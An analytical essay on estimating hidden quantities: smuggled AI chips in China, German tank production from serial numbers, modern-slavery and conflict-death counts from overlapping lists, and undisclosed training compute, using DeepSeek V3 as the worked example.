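The 33% is probably from *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), which estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. The paper bases its estimate on a comparison of the frauds that then came to light at those companies with the frauds found at others. Nothing comparable has happened to the buyers of AI chips, so the chip figure rests on an analogy so far. A sudden inspection of every large server customer in Southeast Asia might provide a similar measurement.

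The detection rate may be lower for chips. Auditors can demand a company's books, while American officials cannot investigate freely inside China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, note that a single American export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Cases also take time to become public. Epoch AI points out that prosecutors announced charges long after officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspected buyer. A list compiled in April 2026 would therefore have missed some smuggling from 2025 that investigators already knew about.

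The fraud estimate, however, is a share of frauds, and the formula requires a share of chips. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, two with 100,000 chips each and eight with 5,000 each. If investigators find both large schemes and one small one, they have detected 30% of the schemes but 85% of the chips. A detection rate taken from fraud would then be much too low, and the resulting estimate much too high. This bias depends on large schemes being easier to find. But the largest smugglers may also be the most professional, and Grunewald and Fist think some such operations may have escaped reporters.

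My overall reading of these arguments would be a range at least as wide as Epoch AI's.

A detection rate also applies only to a particular list of cases. The C4ADS (2026) count covers only chips named in trade and procurement records. It includes 50 shipments through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million. At the Supermicro price of roughly $17,700 per H100e, Epoch AI's median total would be worth about $11.7 billion, and these shipments would be around 0.1% of that. Dividing their value by a 25% detection rate would give about $54 million, which is far too low. The rate for a list of indictments and newspaper investigations is surely higher than 0.1%, but nobody has measured that either.

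### Counting dealers in China

The resale-side estimate avoids this problem by multiplying the number of dealers by what each sells in a year. Dealers need customers, so journalists can find them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising banned chips online, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later and spoke to 11.

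The range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, used in the earlier worked example, comes from Grunewald and Fist. They allowed for the true number being half or double what reporters and their own searches had found. Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200 for 2025 because fewer reports counted dealers that year.

Sales per dealer are much less certain. Adding up news reports, Grunewald and Fist found an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year, or 17 a month. They used this as the bottom of their range and set the top at 1,000 a month because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The median of that range is about eight times the news-report average. At 200 chips each, 75 dealers would have sold only 15,000 chips in 2024, compared with 118,000 in the earlier worked example.

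Some evidence supports the higher figure. In testimony to the US House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described The Information's interviews with people from eight H100 smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of having completed deals worth more than $100 million. "William" handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 chips, more than the 15,000 that 75 dealers would have sold at 200 each. But reporters are more likely to write about large deals, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, so the typical dealer is probably smaller.

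How the simulation draws these volumes also affects the result. If it draws one average and applies it to every dealer, a single high draw makes the estimated market huge, so the interval is very wide. If it draws a separate volume for each dealer, the high and low draws mostly cancel out. The estimated total for 75 dealers is then about 200,000 chips with a standard error of only 16%, which is far more precise than anyone's knowledge of this market. Epoch AI compromised by combining a random factor shared by all dealers with separate variation for each one.

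Epoch AI also raised the ceiling on sales for April to July 2025, when the US had blocked H20 exports and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth during that period. Epoch AI estimated that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. It scaled up its total to cover the rest, which adds 22% if the share is 82%.

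One of Epoch AI's reasons for the 82% is that all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company that arranges its own smuggling does not have to advertise and is harder for journalists to find. Epoch AI also gives a stronger reason, which is that selling these chips is not illegal in China, so buyers can use an open market and have less need to arrange their own imports.

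The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. That median implies that about 574,000 H100e went through dealers, or roughly 400,000 chips at the average capacity in Epoch AI's combined estimate. Over two years, this is around 2,900 chips a year for each of 70 dealers, close to the assumed range's mean of about 2,700. The mean is well above that range's median because a few very large dealers raise it. The resale estimate therefore depends heavily on dealers at the top of the range, and there are only a few reports about them.

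It would also be too high if dealers often sell to each other, since a chip that passes through two of them appears in both dealers' sales.

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two sides to get its combined median of 660,000. On 30 April 2026, the day after it published the model, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimates to its ledger of chip owners. The ledger's figure for smuggled chips is therefore not an independent check on the model.

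### The CNAS estimate and its check

Grunewald and Fist's CNAS estimate for 2024, a median of around 140,000 chips, includes a route that Epoch AI's resale side does not model separately. Besides small dealers buying through shell companies, they considered real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. They assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the middles of these ranges on the logarithmic scale gives

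3.2 × 31,600 × 0.63 ≈ 63,000 chips

They gave a 75% chance that dealers were the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

Before there was much reporting, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated how many chips the same two routes could move in 2025: 14,000 through bulk buying and only 1,500 through small purchases using shell companies. By 2025, Grunewald and Fist gave more weight to the dealers because, they say, nearly all public reporting was about dealers. A year later, the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list both involved companies that bought in bulk. The 2025 weights were for 2024, when bulk buying may really have been rarer, but the kind of smuggling that reporters could find seems to have had a large effect on the model.

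The 2023 forecast was also far below a later estimate. Grunewald and Aird's overall estimate was 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, if smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new measures. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is about 50 times as high and outside the earlier interval. The forecast cannot be scored because nobody knows the true number.

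To check that large-scale smuggling was plausible, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Some sellers stated how much stock they had:

57 server listings × 1,200 chips ≈ 68,000

75 listings for single cards × 400 chips = 30,000

Total ≈ 98,000 chips in December 2024

The figure of 98,000 is close to 140,000, but the listings give the stock on sale at one moment, while the estimate covers sales over a year. If dealers held 98,000 chips and sold 140,000 a year, they had more than eight months of stock, yet reports suggested that buyers waited weeks for delivery. If they sold their whole stock every two months, annual sales would be almost 600,000. It seems more likely that many sellers advertised chips they did not have, or that several advertised the same ones.

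Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest sales would not appear online. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, which seems right. They had also used their own searches to support the model's number of dealers, so the listings were not entirely new evidence.

### Three estimates compared

Epoch AI published a comparison of its results with those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets show 90% intervals, in thousands:

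| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | – | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378 (191–1,012) | 466 (211–1,086) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

ChinaTalk's totals for both years include the CNAS figure for 2024.

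Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. A little under half of the gap in computing capacity therefore comes from the types of chip. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, partly because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model on the black market. ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. This disagreement should be easier to settle than most because photographs, contracts and advertisements often show which model a dealer is selling.

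All three medians lie within each other's intervals, but this is limited corroboration because the intervals are very wide and both later estimates draw on CNAS.

ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 looks too narrow. The top is about three times the bottom, whereas the top of the CNAS interval for 2024 is 45 times the bottom. ChinaTalk based its 2025 projection on the CNAS figure, and a projection should not be much more certain than the estimate it starts from unless the new evidence is very good.

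### Cases since April 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which lists its work on the subject, had no newer smuggling total, but more cases have appeared. In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the Supermicro price, that would be about 17,000 H100e.

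A detection rate of 25% already implies that three quarters of the smuggling was undiscovered. If the California shipments took place before the end of 2025, they may be part of that undiscovered share. Finding them would then raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged, and adding them to the list and dividing by 25% again would wrongly raise the estimate by about 54,000. New cases should raise the total only if they are larger or more frequent than the old estimate implied.

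A much larger allegation may pass that test. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an investigation by The Information, which alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Most were H100s and H200s, so the total would be a little under 240,000 H100e. Reuters could not verify the claim.

The claim overlaps with Epoch AI's Megaspeed case, but the extent is unclear. Most of the chips missing from Nvidia's audit seem to have been Blackwells, which are not among the models Outlook India lists. The alleged total also exceeds Megaspeed's total known imports, which C4ADS puts at $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025. Either the network had other suppliers or one of these figures is wrong.

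If the allegation is true and the chips arrived by the end of 2025, an 80% detection rate is no longer credible. At that rate, the hand calculation gave a smuggled total of 190,000 H100e, with only about 40,000 left to be found, which is less than even half of the alleged quantity. At a 25% rate, about 460,000 were left to be found, enough to include the alleged chips.

Official trade statistics provide some evidence that does not depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs, but the buyer in China has less reason to hide the import. Zucman found a similar gap in records of foreign investments.

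At the Supermicro price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. If the Chinese records use black-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times higher, it would buy 90,000 to 120,000. Some of the gap may not be smuggling. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could create the same mismatch. But if most of the gap is smuggling, a total of 190,000 H100e would leave little or nothing for chips that went through other countries, and C4ADS has traced shipments through Vietnam and India.

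## Sampling a hidden population by serial numbers and overlapping lists

Analysts borrow the detection rate for chip smuggling from other crimes because nobody has counted the smuggling that left no record. Two older methods estimate the unseen part from the sample itself, one using the serial numbers on items that turn up and the other using the overlap between incomplete lists. Both still need assumptions about how items come to be seen, and for some populations those assumptions are as hard to defend as a borrowed detection rate.

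### The highest serial number

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N and an enemy captures k of them. The highest number on a captured tank, m, is a lower bound on N. It is usually less than N, because the two are equal only if the enemy captured the newest tank.

Below m there are m − k numbers that the enemy has not seen, and the captured tanks divide them into k gaps. The average gap is (m − k)/k, which is m/k − 1. If the enemy is equally likely to capture any tank, the gap between m and N is on average as long as the others, so

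N = m + (m/k − 1) = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If the captured tanks have the numbers 31, 78, 112, 145 and 190, then the largest number, m, is 190 and the sample size, k, is 5. The five gaps contain 185 unseen numbers, an average of 37 each. Adding this average to the largest number gives an estimate of 190 + 37 = 227 tanks.

If the true total N is 227, the standard error is about 38 with five captured tanks and would be about 10 with twenty. The error shrinks almost in proportion to the sample size, whereas in an ordinary survey it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the sample size. The range is lopsided because N cannot be below 190, the highest serial number captured, but could be well above 227. The probability of a highest number of 190 or less would be below 5% only if N were about 345 or more.

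### German tanks

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began to analyse markings on captured German equipment. According to *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947), the division started with markings that British experts had already collected from about 2,000 tyres, found on crashed aircraft and in supply dumps, and then moved on to tanks. Most of the first 1,200 or so tank numbers came from captured documents, such as log books and repair records.

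The serial numbers had gaps. Each type of tank had its own series, each maker had bands within that series, and a new model always started at a new hundred, which left the end of the previous hundred unused. The analysts detected these unused numbers from the last two digits. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the observed numbers fell in the lowest quarter of a hundred and 10% in the highest. If the lowest quarter was always full, the Germans had used about 60% of the available numbers, and an analyst who ignored the gaps would have overestimated production by two thirds.

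After the war, the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry gave the true monthly output:

| Month | True output | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates were wrong by 39%, 10% and 4%. The conventional estimates, the combined view of American and British agencies in August 1942, were 4.5 to 8 times too high. Ruggles and Brodie explain that analysts had so many contradictory reports that they could find one to support any rate of output for any factory. Analysts therefore relied on their sense of what was reasonable, which German propaganda had influenced.

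Just before the Normandy landings, the Western Allies had only two Panther tanks to examine. The wheels had rubber tyres, and each tyre carried the number of the mould it came from. On one tank, about 20 tyres came from the same company and the highest mould number was 77, so

77 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 ≈ 80 moulds

The analysts asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, and allowed for replacements. They estimated production at 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, and the true figure was 276. The close agreement was probably partly luck, because estimating tanks from moulds required several more assumptions, including that the moulds were working at full capacity.

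### When serial numbers mislead

The same office underestimated assault gun production by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943. Its field teams had neglected assault guns, and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy", so the sample broke the assumption that every item is equally likely to turn up. The analysts had estimates from the numbers on the guns themselves that were about right, but did not adopt them.

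The first report on V-2 rockets gave a minimum of 670 when the Germans had made 1,900. Most of the uncounted rockets were test models numbered in a separate series, and none of those had landed in England or Belgium. Later V-2 estimates were never more than 17% off. For the V-1 flying bomb, the analysts had to rely on the serial numbers of components. These implied 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal probably kept the number of finished bombs below 6,000.

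A manufacturer who expects this kind of analysis can easily defeat it by giving each item a random number from a very large range and keeping a private list of what the numbers mean. Skipping blocks of numbers makes the estimate too high, and starting a second series makes it too low. The Germans replaced makers' names with three-letter codes after 1940, but they kept numbering tanks in order because they needed the numbers to manage spare parts. The mathematician John D. Cook writes that a later American attempt to count Soviet strategic bombers by serial number backfired. In 1958, military intelligence expected the Soviet Union to soon have 700 of them.

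Serial numbers would be less useful for estimating smuggled AI chips. Analysts could use them to estimate how many chips Nvidia has made, but its revenue already indicates that, and a smuggled chip has the same kind of number as a legal one. They might help with Huawei, whose output is disputed, if Huawei numbers its chips in order and analysts can examine enough of them. For smuggled chips, they would mainly help analysts tell whether two sources have seen the same chip.

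### The overlap between two lists

Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the second method, capture-recapture, with fish in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 includes 20 of the marked fish, or 20% of them. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the second catch is also 20% of all the fish in the pond, so there are 500.

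With n₁ cases on the first list, n₂ on the second and m now standing for the cases on both,

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The fraction m/n₁ is the detection rate of the second list, and here the data supply it.

The formula depends on four assumptions, including that nothing enters or leaves the population between the two counts and that the matching between them is correct. Suppose a pond holds 500 fish. If half the marked fish swim away and newcomers replace them, the second catch will include only about 10 marked fish and the estimate will be 1,000. If instead 5 of the 20 marked fish in the second catch have lost their marks, the estimate will be 667.

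Every fish should also have the same chance of capture. Suppose that half the fish are bold, with a 36% chance of being in each catch, and half are shy, with a 4% chance. Each catch still contains about 100 fish, but about 33 fish, nearly all of them bold, appear in both, which lowers the estimate to about 305.

Finally, the lists must be independent, so that being on one does not change the chance of being on the other. Keeping both lists at 100 and the true total at 500, dependence has these effects:

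| Share of the first list that is also on the second | Cases on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (positive dependence) | 40 | 250 |
| 20% (independence) | 20 | 500 |
| 10% (negative dependence) | 10 | 1,000 |

Two lists are positively dependent when one agency refers its cases to another, which increases the overlap, and negatively dependent when people who have gone to one agency have no reason to go to the other, which reduces it. Doubling the overlap halves the estimate. With only two lists, researchers cannot tell from the data which kind of dependence is present.

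### Three or more lists

With a third list, analysts can measure some of the dependence between lists. Statisticians call estimation from more than two lists multiple systems estimation, and they usually use a log-linear model. In this model, the expected number of cases in each combination of lists is a constant multiplied by a factor for each list and a factor for each pair of lists in the combination, so the logarithm of the expected number is a sum of terms. The constant is the expected number of cases on no list, which is the number the analyst wants.

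Three lists, A, B and C, might give these invented counts:

| Lists | Cases |
|---|---|
| A only | 100 |
| B only | 120 |
| C only | 80 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 20 |
| B and C | 20 |
| All three | 10 |

Among the 130 cases on list C, 10 are also on both A and B, 20 on A alone, 20 on B alone and 80 on neither. The odds ratio, (10 × 80)/(20 × 20), is 2, so A and B tend to find the same cases. If it is also 2 among cases that are not on C, then

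30 × unseen / (100 × 120) = 2, so unseen = 800

Adding the 380 observed cases gives a total of 1,180.

The weak point is the assumption that A and B depend on each other in the same way outside list C as inside it. If the odds ratio outside C were 1, the total would be 780, and if it were 4, the total would be 1,980. All three answers fit the seven observed counts perfectly. The assumption cannot be tested without knowing the number of cases on no list, which is what the method has to estimate.

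More lists do not remove this difficulty. With five lists there are 31 observable combinations, but the full model has 32 unknowns. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, prove that in large samples the usual models estimate the number of unseen cases as the true number times e^γ, where γ is the interaction among all the lists, which the models set to zero. They also calculate that when some people are moderately easier to find than others and about three quarters of the population is on no list, the estimate is about half the true total. Using six lists instead of three makes little difference.

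### Victims of modern slavery in Britain

Bernard Silverman applied this method to victims of human trafficking while he was chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Silverman sorted them into five lists according to who had reported them: local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, the police (including the agency itself), other government bodies, and the general public. Only 221 people were on more than one list.

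Applying the two-list formula to pairs of his lists shows how much dependence matters:

| Pair of lists | Cases on each | Cases on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 and 567 | 18 | 3,000 |
| Police and charities | 1,169 and 567 | 68 | 9,700 |
| Police and other government bodies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,600 |
| Charities and the public | 567 and 336 | 1 | 190,000 |

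Silverman suggests that local authorities and charities refer victims to each other, which would explain the large overlap between their lists. Reports from the public often lack the details needed to match them with other records. The estimate of 190,000 is based on a single matched person, and one more match would halve it.

Silverman started with a log-linear model that treated the lists as independent. He then added pair factors one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the fit, until the model had six of the ten possible pairs. It gave a total of 11,313, with a 95% interval of 9,918 to 13,046. The government published this estimate as 10,000 to 13,000 in the run-up to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman described the findings as tentative. Leaving out the public's reports changed them only slightly.

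Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that the interval was far too narrow. Silverman had used the data to choose which pairs to include, then calculated the interval as though he had known the right pairs in advance. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten pairs, the estimate barely changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. They also objected that nobody had justified leaving out interactions among three or more lists. As a warning, they cited two studies of Dutch victims in 2014 that produced estimates of 17,812 and 7,840, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. They concluded that the method is unsuitable for this purpose.

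Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*, and Whitehead and colleagues replied the same year. In *Multiple‐systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, Silverman himself later found that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different estimates, and that other ways of fitting may select one of these models. He developed a Bayesian method that he considered more stable.

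Binette and Steorts found the same sensitivity in a refined version of Silverman's approach. The interval for Britain was about 10,000 to 15,000 with one threshold for including a pair of lists, and 10,000 to 30,000 with a very slightly stricter one.

Binette and Steorts also ran a test with known answers, using an approach that Hook and Regal had earlier applied to disease statistics. The local authorities' list has 94 people, of whom 40 are also on another list. They gave the models only the records of those 40 and had them estimate the full 94. They repeated this with ten other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, and set aside one that had no overlaps. The refined version's 95% intervals contained the true number 90% of the time, and its estimates were typically about 15% too low. Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but everyone in the test was on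 at least one list, so it provides little evidence about victims who avoid every agency.

The evidence that most victims were unknown to the authorities is stronger than the evidence for the upper limit of 13,000. Even the low end of Whitehead and colleagues' wider interval is more than twice the number of known cases. Differences in how easy victims are to find could well make the true total higher still, but ignoring an interaction among several lists could make the estimate too high.

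### Deaths in Peru's internal conflict

A dispute over the conflict between Peru's state and the Shining Path guerrillas from 1980 to 2000 concerned both how many people died and who killed them. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had records of about 24,000 people killed or missing. In 2003 it used overlapping lists to estimate a total of 69,280 deaths (95% interval 61,007 to 77,552), and it attributed 46% of them to the Shining Path and 30% to the state.

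The commission's interviews had recorded many killings by the Shining Path, but the other lists contained few. Because the lists overlapped so little, the commission estimated the Shining Path's killings indirectly, by subtraction. The economist Silvio Rendon argued in 2019 that a direct estimate was possible. He obtained a total of about 48,000, far below the commission's interval, and attributed more deaths to the state than to the Shining Path.

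Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the commission's estimate, published a rebuttal. In a later analysis that added another list, they and a colleague estimated about 58,000 deaths and again found that the Shining Path was probably responsible for the most. Their total is about midway between the two earlier ones, but there is no complete count to check any of the three against.

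### What an overlap would reveal about smuggled chips

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips had been sold in China in about three months, which Epoch AI converts to around 24,000 chips. Some of these may be among the chips in the Supermicro indictment, but Epoch AI says it cannot tell how many. The newspaper often mentioned Supermicro servers, but it also mentioned servers from Dell and Asus, and smaller smugglers handled Supermicro products too.

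Suppose that prosecutors could show that 20,000 of the chips in their case reached China in the same months. (This number and the overlaps below are invented.) The total for those months would then be 20,000 × 24,000 divided by the number of chips on both lists:

| Chips on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 240,000 |
| 6,000 | 80,000 |
| 12,000 | 40,000 |

The first result would be nearly as high as Epoch AI's median for the whole of 2025.

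Finding the real overlap would require the serial number and arrival date of every chip or server on each list. The Financial Times would need records of individual servers, because a sales total can't be matched against another list. If smugglers removed the labels, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, some matches would be missed. Missing a third of 6,000 matches would raise the estimate from 80,000 to 120,000.

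Chips also arrive in shipments, so 6,000 chips found on both lists might come from only three shipments. Treating each chip as a separate observation would give a standard error of about 1%. If the lists consist of 10 and 12 shipments of similar size, with three in common, the standard error is closer to 40%. The records would therefore also have to show which chips arrived together.

Dependence between the lists could bias the estimate in either direction. A very large dealer is easier for both reporters and prosecutors to find, and prosecutors can follow up newspaper stories. Both effects would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. But reporters mostly find chips on the open market, while prosecutors may concentrate on bulk orders that go straight to one buyer. That would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Unlike someone studying fish, an analyst cannot design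 these lists to be independent. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) notes the same problem with most human-rights data.

It would be easier to start with the dealers, because the two newspapers would only have to compare names. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 dealers and The New York Times found nearly 100. If 50 were on both lists, the formula would give 70 × 100 / 50 = 140 dealers, near the top of Grunewald and Fist's range. The result would probably be too low, because both newspapers were more likely to find dealers who advertise, and it would leave out any dealer neither could have found.

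## Estimating training compute that a developer has not disclosed

An analyst who has no lists of chips or dealers to compare can start from the AI models that the chips were used to train. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is called its training compute. For a large model this number is huge, and someone had to own or rent enough chips to perform the operations. Many leading developers keep the number secret, although it can affect how the law treats their models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

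A model's training compute is not enough to determine how many chips its developer has, because it also depends on how long the chips ran. A thousand chips running for 100 days can perform as many operations as 10,000 chips running for ten days.

### Four routes

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, this gives

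training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of their parts. Only these active parameters count.

The second route uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data. The peak depends on the number format. For example, Nvidia's Hopper chips can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

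An analyst who knows only what a run cost can divide the cost by the hourly rent of a chip to get chip-hours, then continue as before. Comments from Anthropic suggest that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, $30 million buys 10 to 20 million chip-hours. H100s running at 30% to 50% utilisation would perform between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, presumably because "a few tens of millions" could mean much more than $30 million.

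The fourth route uses benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI left models with known compute out of the fit and estimated their compute this way, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

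These curves also go out of date, because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates a somewhat faster rate of improvement than earlier work did. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a curve fitted to models from a year ago gives an estimate four times too high.

| Route | What the analyst needs | Who has it |
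|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | Active parameters, number of tokens | The developer; anyone can count the parameters of a published model |
| Hardware | Chips, time, number format, utilisation | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents |
| Money | Cost of the run, price per chip-hour | The developer and perhaps its investors; rents are easier to find |
| Benchmarks | Test scores, similar models with known compute | Anyone who can use the model |

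### DeepSeek V3 by two routes

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one of its training runs in enough detail to compare two of these routes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s. An H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so

operations required = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

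operations possible at peak speed = 2.788 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴

utilisation = 3.3 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 33%

The hours include 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the refinement that follows the main stage. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only that main stage, called pre-training, where utilisation was about 35%.

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, however, and utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI calculated 23% because it assumed that DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version of the H800. DeepSeek later described its chips as the faster SXM version in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), so 17% is probably more accurate.

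A figure that low is believable for V3. Its experts are spread across many chips that must constantly exchange data. The H800's links to neighbouring chips have less than half the bandwidth of the H100's. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this exchange alone could take 11 days of a 55-day run if all of it went over the slower network between servers.

The comparison would catch some false reports and miss others:

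| What DeepSeek really used | Utilisation, 16-bit peak | Utilisation, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| The reported hours and tokens | 33% | 17% |
| 1.5 times the hours | 22% | 11% |
| 3 times the hours | 11% | 6% |
| Twice the tokens | 66% | 33% |
| Twice the hours and twice the tokens | 33% | 17% |

Tripling the hours would imply surprisingly poor engineering, but none of these cases is impossible. The second case is the allowance ChinaTalk made for under-reporting when it used DeepSeek's hours to estimate China's total demand. Given the reported tokens, the chips would have had to run faster than their 8-bit peak only if DeepSeek had claimed fewer than about 460,000 hours. If DeepSeek had understated hours and tokens by the same factor, the two estimates would still agree.

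DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.576 million provides no further check, because DeepSeek simply multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2.

Some people doubted the figures because V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice the compute. This reasoning is an informal version of the benchmark method and has the same weakness. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage to better algorithms and finds no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported. If anything, it thinks the reported hours are high for a model of this design.

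### What outsiders can verify

DeepSeek has published V3's weights, the final values of its parameters, so anyone can check its size. Epoch AI did this for the experts using the model's public configuration file:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, which leaves 17 billion outside these experts. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or about 20 billion parameters across all the layers. Adding the other 17 billion gives the 37 billion that DeepSeek reported.

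The weights do not show how many tokens DeepSeek used. Epoch AI says 14.8 trillion is in line with other models of this size, but that only makes the figure plausible. Outsiders could test the reported hours per token by briefly training a model of the same design on a similar cluster. This is feasible, since *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests on more than 2,000 H100s. The test would not show how long DeepSeek's own run lasted.

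In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group, published a way to identify the type of chip a model was trained on. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, a chip divides the work of generating these numbers among its processor cores, so their pattern depends on how many cores the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, while the newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

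According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identified V3's chips as Hopper, as DeepSeek had said. But H800s, H100s and H200s leave the same pattern, so the result does not show whether DeepSeek used H800s, which were legal at first, or banned H100s. A developer who knew about the method could presumably generate the starting numbers on one kind of chip and train on another.

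Even so, this is useful evidence, because many developers do not disclose their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 4,000 of the most downloaded open models and found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of them.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek reported training V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would need 57 days to supply the reported GPU-hours. In January 2025, headlines presented the cost of this run, rounded to $6 million, as the cost of the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) replied that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

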